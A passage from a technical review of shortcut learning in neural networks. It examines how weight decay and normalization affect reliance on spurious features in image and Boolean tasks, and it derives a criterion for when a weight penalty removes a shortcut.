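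They say the difference arises because group normalization preserves the relative sizes of channels and batch normalization has learnable scales that decay can act on. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) defines the method as dividing the channels into groups and computing one mean and variance per group. ResNet18's first layers have 64 channels, so with 32 groups, each group holds two channels, and only those two keep their relative size. The learnable scales can't explain the difference either, because group normalization has just as many scales and shifts as batch normalization. Both networks have 11,173,962 parameters, 9,600 more than the version without normalization.

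A simpler possibility is that removing the border disrupts group normalization at test time. Group normalization computes its mean and variance from each test image, so a change at the edge affects features everywhere. Batch normalization uses averages stored during training, which don't change when the border is removed. In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained networks with small local filters to output the position of each element in a sequence of random noise. Without normalization, the networks succeeded only near the ends, but with normalization, including group normalization, information from the ends spread across the whole sequence. Nobody seems to have tested whether this effect explains the 50.5%, but replacing the coloured border with a grey one instead of removing it would be an easy check.

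### Waterbirds and CelebA

On Waterbirds, Khanh and Hoa trained the small network from random weights at six values of λ between 0.0001 and 1.0. Worst-group accuracy was between 7% and 9% at every value, with no clear trend. The norm still grew at λ = 0.1 and fell only at λ = 0.3 and above, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell at λ = 0.05 and above.

The smaller number of training steps is a simpler explanation for the later onset than Khanh and Hoa's, which is that the images are larger and have richer backgrounds. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, so 100 epochs in batches of 64 take about 7,500 steps, a fifth of the number on CIFAR-10. λ therefore has to be about five times as large, 0.25 instead of 0.05, to produce the same total shrinkage.

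They attribute the low worst-group accuracy to the background affecting every layer, which leaves no clear gap in norm between the shortcut and core solutions. But a small network trained from scratch on so few photographs may never have learned to recognize the birds. The pretrained ResNet50 in the group DRO study reached 60.0% on the worst group under ERM. If the small network couldn't learn the core solution, the experiment doesn't test which solution has the lower norm.

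Their CelebA task was to detect smiling, with blond hair as the shortcut rather than the label. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over two seeds, was 89.1% at λ = 0.001, 88.0% at λ = 0.1 and 87.0% at λ = 1.0. Average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.2%. At the weakest decay, the worst group was less than two points below average, so the network hardly relied on the shortcut and decay had little to remove. The gap grew to about three points at λ = 1.0, so there is no sign that decay helped.

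### What the evidence supports

Khanh and Hoa count five of six predictions as confirmed on CIFAR-10, four of six on CelebA and two of six on Waterbirds. Several of these predictions provide little evidence about shortcuts. One is that stronger decay leaves a smaller norm, which would usually happen whatever features the network had learned. On CelebA, they also count the fall in worst-group accuracy with increasing λ as a confirmed prediction, although the theory's central claim is that decay can remove shortcuts.

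The central assumption, that the shortcut solution has the larger norm, remains untested on images. Khanh and Hoa compare the norms of networks trained with different λ. On CelebA, for instance, the squared norm was 20,198 at λ = 0.001 and 546 at λ = 1.0. Decay therefore shrinks the weights, but neither number is the norm of a pure shortcut solution or a pure core solution. In a discussion of large language models, Khanh and Hoa state that the shortcut solution has the lower norm. If so, the logarithm in their delay law would be negative, and weight decay would preserve the shortcut.

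The results support some narrower conclusions. Very strong decay harmed object recognition in both networks without normalization. A near-perfect shortcut left the small network much worse at recognizing objects, and a perfect one left it at chance. In ResNet18 without normalization, accuracy was higher with moderate decay than with weak or strong decay, a result worth repeating with more seeds. Khanh and Hoa also report their unfavourable results, including the failed delay law and the drop with group normalization.

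No independent replication of the border experiments appears to have been published. The three arithmetic papers come from the same lead author, Truong Xuan Khanh, and don't study image shortcuts. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* finds that normalization separates the weight norm from the function the network computes, which weakens the case for treating the batch-normalized runs as evidence about the norm. Truong and colleagues recommend tracking only the weights after the last normalization layer in such networks.

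### Measuring the two norms directly

A better test would build the two competing solutions separately, as Varma and colleagues did in arithmetic, and compare their norms at equal output. To get the core solution, the test would train a network on photographs that are each given a new random border colour every time they appear. The border then carries no information about the label, so the network has to fit every label using the photograph. If it learns to ignore the border, it also fits the original training images.

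Shuffling the photographs while keeping each border with its label gives a training set for the shortcut solution. At ρ = 0.95, the border still matches the label on 95% of the images, but the photographs no longer predict the label. The network therefore has to use the border and memorize the 2,500 images whose border doesn't match their label.

The comparison also needs a common output scale. In a seven-layer network with ReLU activations, no biases and no normalization, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c⁷. If such a network has squared norm V and a smallest training margin m > 0, its squared norm at margin one is

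V/m^(2/7).

Training may not find the smallest possible norm for either solution, so each measurement needs several seeds and long runs with small λ.

Varying the number of images with the wrong border would then test the explanation. The norm of the shortcut solution should rise with that number and may eventually exceed the norm of the core solution. If the norm determines which solution a network learns, networks trained in the ordinary way should switch from the border to the object at about the number where the two norms are equal. Changing λ should affect how long the switch takes but not the number at which it happens, as long as λ is small enough to allow a perfect fit.

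Starting ordinary training from each of the two solutions would test both directions. Below the crossing point, weight decay should make even a network that starts out using the object switch to the border. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports something similar in transformers that had to tell whether the sum of a sequence was odd or even and could use its largest number as a shortcut. At a weight decay of 0.4, 21 runs of one model passed the threshold for generalization, but 15 later fell back almost to shortcut performance.

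Two controls would help isolate the cause. The first would repeat the λ sweep at ρ = 0.1, where all ten colours are equally likely for every class, to measure how much weight decay improves object recognition when the border is useless. The second would hold the norm fixed and divide the outputs by a constant, as Truong did, to separate the effect of the norm from that of the output scale.

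## Boolean features: why a shortcut can stay after the core feature is learned

In small networks trained on strings of bits, each input weight belongs to a known bit, so we can see which input weights serve the core feature and which serve the shortcut. We couldn't separate the weights this way in the border experiments. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets in which the core feature depends on some bits and the shortcut on others. Their networks learned the core feature well but still kept the shortcut.

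### Parity and staircase functions

Each bit is +1 or −1. A function f_c of the core bits gives the label, and a function f_s of separate shortcut bits agrees with the label on a fraction ρ of examples. Any remaining bits are irrelevant.

Qiu and colleagues use two kinds of function. The parity of d bits is their product, so flipping any one bit flips the output, and knowing all but one of the bits reveals nothing about the output. A staircase function computes x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d and outputs +1 if the sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. In a staircase, x₁ alone predicts the output better than chance, and each product the network learns helps it find the next. Learning time grows exponentially with d for parity but only polynomially for staircases. The shortcut is made simpler than the core feature by giving it fewer bits.

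The main network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the main experiments, training uses fresh examples at every step, so the network can't memorize the minority examples. A network that uses only the shortcut keeps getting them wrong, which always leaves some pressure to learn the core feature.

The researchers measure the network's reliance on each feature by testing it on examples where the two features are independent. They also fit a new output layer on such examples to predict f_c or f_s, which shows whether the hidden layer still encodes that feature.

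### Separate groups of neurons

At ρ = 0.9, the two features ended up in different hidden neurons. This happened with a 4-bit parity as the shortcut and a 10-bit parity as the core feature, and with staircases of degree 7 and 14. The shortcut neurons formed first, and almost all of them stayed on the shortcut bits. The core neurons developed gradually from neurons that hadn't learned the shortcut, and the remaining neurons kept small weights throughout. A four-layer network trained on a staircase task separated the features in the same way.

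The network learns the shortcut first because the shortcut has the larger gradient at the start. When the shortcut is a parity of s bits and the core feature is a parity of c bits, in an input of n bits, the initial gradient that distinguishes the shortcut bits is larger than the one that distinguishes the core bits by a factor that grows roughly like (2ρ − 1)·n^((c−s)/2).

Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns the core feature more slowly. The best score it can give using the shortcut alone is log(ρ/(1 − ρ))·f_s, which is +2.2 or −2.2 at ρ = 0.9. When the network gives this score, most examples already have a low loss. Qiu and colleagues prove that the gradient for the core feature is then 4ρ(1 − ρ) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.96 at ρ = 0.6, 0.36 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. In their experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature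 changed little up to about ρ = 0.8 and then rose steeply.

One proposed reason that shortcut neurons don't become core neurons is that, in an idealized network, a neuron whose weights lie mostly on the shortcut bits receives an average gradient of zero on the core bits. This argument requires that the shortcut bits alone determine whether the neuron is active, a condition that can fail when the bits' contributions cancel.

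The evidence for separate groups is weaker in image networks. For ResNet50, the researchers fitted one output layer to the core feature and another to the shortcut, then counted the units with large weights in each. On Waterbirds they found 135 core units and 72 shortcut units, with 6 in both groups. On CelebA the numbers were 149, 134 and 12. But ResNet50 passes 2,048 units to its output layer, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 5 units on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. The overlaps rule out heavy sharing, but they are no smaller than chance would produce.

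No one has yet proved that the core and shortcut neurons have to stay separate. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also assumes they are separate, though it allows connections between them.

### Persistence, with and without regularization

As the core neurons grow, the network's predictions depend less on the shortcut. At high ρ, however, a new output layer trained on the hidden layer can still predict the shortcut, and the weights on the shortcut neurons stay large. The mean weight was 0.97 for shortcut neurons and 1.53 for core neurons in the parity network, and 0.77 and 1.38 in the staircase network. Last-layer retraining on balanced data cut both shortcut means to 0.01. When ρ was around 0.6, the shortcut became much harder to predict from the hidden layer once the network had learned the core feature, and the weights on the shortcut neurons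 fell considerably.

Qiu and colleagues report that the shortcut persists at high ρ even with regularization, and that above some regularization strength the network can't learn the core feature at all. Their appendix compares learning curves at several values of weight decay. The default for the Boolean tasks is λ = 0, with SGD at a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 64 and a momentum of 0.5. Unless a run used other settings, the fading near ρ = 0.6 happened without weight decay. They also didn't measure how much norm each feature needs, so the comparison shows that the shortcut survived weight decay but not why.

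### A theorem for extreme correlation

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a very small case of this kind. The label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, which is +1 when they differ. The shortcut is a single bit, x₃, and the other d − 3 bits are noise. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network using SGD on fresh examples, without weight decay.

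The theorem applies when the correlation is so strong that the minority share, 1 − ρ, shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. It also requires small starting weights, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. It covers only the first log(d)/η training steps, up to a small factor, where η is the learning rate. That would be long enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. With the shortcut, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority for a large constant C, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C).

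The proof follows the weights through training. The shortcut weights grow exponentially at first, because x₃ predicts the label by itself while neither x₁ nor x₂ does. Write m for the average amount the shortcut adds to a majority example's margin. The growth rate of the shortcut weights is then proportional to

ρ − 1/(1 + e^(−m)),

which reaches zero at m = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the same score that Qiu and colleagues derive. Under extreme correlation, the run ends before m gets that far. The shortcut keeps growing, and the large majority margins leave almost no gradient for XOR.

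At more moderate correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations, mostly with d = 100. The shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The neurons again split into separate groups, and the XOR group was larger when ρ was lower. At low enough ρ, the networks eventually classified both groups of examples perfectly, but they never fully lost the shortcut. These runs used no weight decay, so they show the effect of the loss alone.

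The paper also estimates when XOR overtakes the shortcut in a single idealized neuron. In this neuron, the core weight grows at the rate 2ρ(1 − ρ)·log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 0.40 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.99. The estimate is unreliable at moderate correlations, however. The rate is only 0.19 at ρ = 0.6, which implies slower core learning than at ρ = 0.9, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues observed in their tasks. The mismatch probably arises because the idealized neuron holds both features and has an output weight tied to its shortcut weight, whereas the simulated networks use separate neurons.

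### How much shortcut the loss favours

To explain the persistence, Qiu and colleagues consider a network that has learned both features perfectly. Its output is γc·f_c + γs·f_s, where γc and γs are the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut. Majority examples have margin γc + γs and minority examples have margin γc − γs, so the average loss is

ρ·ℓ(γc + γs) + (1 − ρ)·ℓ(γc − γs), with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

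For a fixed γc, the best γs is where the pull from the majority equals the pull from the minority:

ρ/(1 + e^(γc+γs)) = (1 − ρ)/(1 + e^(γc−γs)).

When γc is large, the 1 in each denominator hardly matters. Both sides then contain the factor e^(−γc), which cancels and leaves e^(2γs) = ρ/(1 − ρ), so

γs → ½·log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.9, the best shortcut contribution γs is 2.20 when the core contribution γc is 0, 1.28 when γc = 2 and 1.11 when γc = 5. It approaches 1.10 as γc grows. A large core contribution therefore roughly halves the best shortcut contribution but doesn't remove it.

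This contradicts the paper's claim that the optimum is at γc → ∞ with γs → 0 and that the shortcut survives because training is limited in length. On this loss, the shortcut would survive even unlimited training. The paper's plot fits the corrected limit, since the best γs doesn't fall significantly over the range of γc that training can reach.

The ratio γs/γc tends to zero because γc keeps growing while γs levels off. For a linear model of the two features, the ratio falls at the slow 1/log t rate described earlier.

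As in the linear examples, a surviving shortcut doesn't necessarily cause errors. With γc = 5 and γs = 1.1, minority examples still have a margin of 3.9. But if new inputs carry the core feature at only a fifth of its usual strength, its contribution falls to 1.0, below the shortcut's 1.1, and the network misclassifies minority examples.

The loss alone doesn't explain why the shortcut fades near ρ = 0.6. As γc grows, the best γs there falls from 0.41 to 0.20. It starts lower than at ρ = 0.9 but also falls by about half, so the loss doesn't explain why the shortcut would lose a larger share of its strength.

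### When weight decay removes the shortcut: an illustration

Adding a weight penalty to this loss gives a simple criterion for when weight decay removes the shortcut. The derivation is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it assumes a two-layer ReLU network in which separate neurons compute the two features.

A hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight a has the penalty (λ/2)(‖w‖² + a²). Doubling w and halving a leaves its output unchanged, so for a given output the penalty is smallest when ‖w‖ and |a| are equal, where it is λ·|a|·‖w‖. Multiplying both w and a by √2 doubles the neuron's output and also doubles the penalty. The smallest penalty for a contribution γ is therefore proportional to γ.

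Let κc be the smallest total of |a|·‖w‖ with which core neurons can produce f_c at size one, and let κs be the same for the shortcut. The network then minimizes

ρ·ℓ(γc + γs) + (1 − ρ)·ℓ(γc − γs) + λκc·γc + λκs·γs, with γc ≥ 0 and γs ≥ 0.

Suppose the minimum has γs = 0 and γc > 0. Every example then has the same margin, γc, and the loss pulls each margin upwards with the same strength, g = 1/(1 + e^(γc)). Raising γc raises every margin, so the pull on it is g, which has to equal its cost. Raising γs raises the majority margins and lowers the minority ones, so the pull on it is ρg − (1 − ρ)g, which must not exceed its cost. The two first-order conditions are

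g = λκc and (2ρ − 1)·g ≤ λκs.

Substituting the first into the second cancels λ:

**κs ≥ (2ρ − 1)·κc.**

The penalized loss is convex in γc and γs, so any point that meets both conditions is the minimum. Since g can't exceed ½, γc can be positive only if λκc < ½. In that range, decay removes the shortcut entirely exactly when κs is at least 2ρ − 1 times κc. This minimum ratio is 20% at ρ = 0.6, 80% at ρ = 0.9 and 98% at ρ = 0.99.

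λ drops out because the core feature grows until the remaining pull equals its own cost. Halving λ halves the cost of the shortcut, but it also halves the pull that the core feature leaves for the shortcut.

The table compares two shortcuts at ρ = 0.9, one with κ = 0.8 and the other with κ = 0.5. The core feature has κc = 1.

| λ | γc, shortcut at 80% | γs, shortcut at 80% | γc, shortcut at 50% | γs, shortcut at 50% |
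|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0 | 4.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

When the shortcut needs smaller weights than the core feature, no value of λ removes the shortcut and keeps the core feature. Stronger decay mainly shrinks the core feature, and above λ = 0.2 the network gets minority examples wrong. From λ = 0.3 it uses only the shortcut, and from λ = 0.8 it uses neither feature. This fits Qiu and colleagues' report that too much regularization prevents the network from learning the core feature. A shortcut that needs very small weights also reduces the largest λ at which the network can learn the core feature by a factor of 4ρ(1 − ρ), the same factor they derived for the gradient.

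Weak decay still reduces a cheap shortcut somewhat. As λ goes to zero, γs tends to

½·[log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) − log((κc + κs)/(κc − κs))],

which is 0.55 for the shortcut at 50%, compared with 1.10 for the unpenalized loss.

### Why a squared penalty on a linear model leaves some shortcut

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is proportional to its weight, so the weight penalty on the shortcut is proportional to γs² and has zero slope at γs = 0. The pull towards the shortcut at that point is (2ρ − 1)·g, which is positive whenever ρ is above one half. Adding a small amount of the shortcut then reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. Ridge regression moved weight onto a correlated shortcut for the same reason.

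In the linear model with ρ = 0.9, γs approaches its unpenalized limit of 1.10 as λ goes to zero, while γc grows without bound. The shortcut's share of the weights therefore goes to zero, as it does in the minimum-norm separator for two such features, but the shortcut still contributes to the score.

### The costs in the XOR and parity tasks

The XOR task is small enough to work out both κc and κs. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the smallest ideal XOR network has four neurons, each with input weights of norm √2 and an output weight of size ½, so κc = 2√2, or about 2.83. The shortcut x₃ equals max(0, x₃) − max(0, −x₃), which takes two neurons with weights of size one, so κs = 2. Since κs is 71% of κc, the criterion predicts that weight decay removes the shortcut up to about ρ = 0.85.

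Neurons that mix the features lower this limit. If each of the four XOR neurons gets a small weight on x₃, of size ε and with the same sign as the neuron's output weight, majority margins rise by ε/2 and minority margins fall by 3ε/2. The average margin therefore rises if ρ is above 0.75. Each neuron's norm grows only in proportion to ε², so for small ε this gain outweighs the added weight penalty. With mixed neurons allowed, exact removal holds only up to ρ = 0.75. The criterion assumes separate neurons, so here it overstates the range of ρ over which weight decay removes the shortcut exactly.

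A rough estimate of the weight size needed for parity comes from a network that reads only the sum of the k bits. The sum changes in steps of two and the parity flips at every step, so the network has to produce a zigzag with k − 1 corners. Each corner takes one neuron with input weights of norm √k and an output weight of size 2, and one more neuron with output weight 1 sets the first slope. Without the bias terms, the sum over all neurons of input norm times output weight size is (2k − 1)·√k, which is 14 for 4 bits and about 60 for 10 bits.

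By this estimate, the 4-bit shortcut adds 23% as much weight-decay penalty as the 10-bit core feature, well below the 80% needed for decay to remove it at ρ = 0.9. Networks with smaller penalties may exist, but even if the penalty grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the share would be 40%. The criterion is therefore consistent with the finding that regularization didn't remove the shortcut at high ρ. At ρ = 0.6 the required share is 20%, so decay could remove the shortcut. The observed fading isn't evidence of this if those runs used the default of λ = 0, which applies no decay.

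### What the criterion assumes

The criterion describes the minimum of the penalized loss, and training may take a long time to reach it. Once the core feature has settled, plain SGD shrinks the shortcut's contribution at each step by the fraction

2ηλ·(1 − (2ρ − 1)·κc/κs).

The waiting time is therefore proportional to 1/λ, as in the arithmetic experiments, even though λ doesn't affect whether removal happens. Suppose weight decay penalizes the two features equally and ρ = 0.9. With the default learning rate and momentum in the Boolean experiments, halving the shortcut at λ = 0.01 would take about 870,000 steps, or roughly 5,500 epochs of 10,000 examples. In a shorter run, the shortcut could appear to persist even where the criterion predicts removal.

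The derivation also assumes that the core feature is never wrong, that the network can't memorize examples, and that both layers have an ordinary L2 penalty. AdamW can lead to different solutions, and normalization would change how a neuron's output depends on its weights.

In a network with L layers, no biases and a separate path for each feature, the weight decay penalty for a contribution γ is proportional to γ^(2/L). With three or more layers, even a small contribution from the shortcut adds a disproportionately large penalty. A network without the shortcut is therefore at a local minimum for any ρ, while a network that has already learned the shortcut may settle at a different one. Whether the network keeps the shortcut could therefore depend on which feature it learns first, and in these experiments it usually learned the shortcut first.

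The XOR simulations directly test the two-layer case. With a small decay term and long enough training, the shortcut should disappear at ρ = 0.7 and remain at ρ = 0.9, and changing λ should affect only how long this takes.
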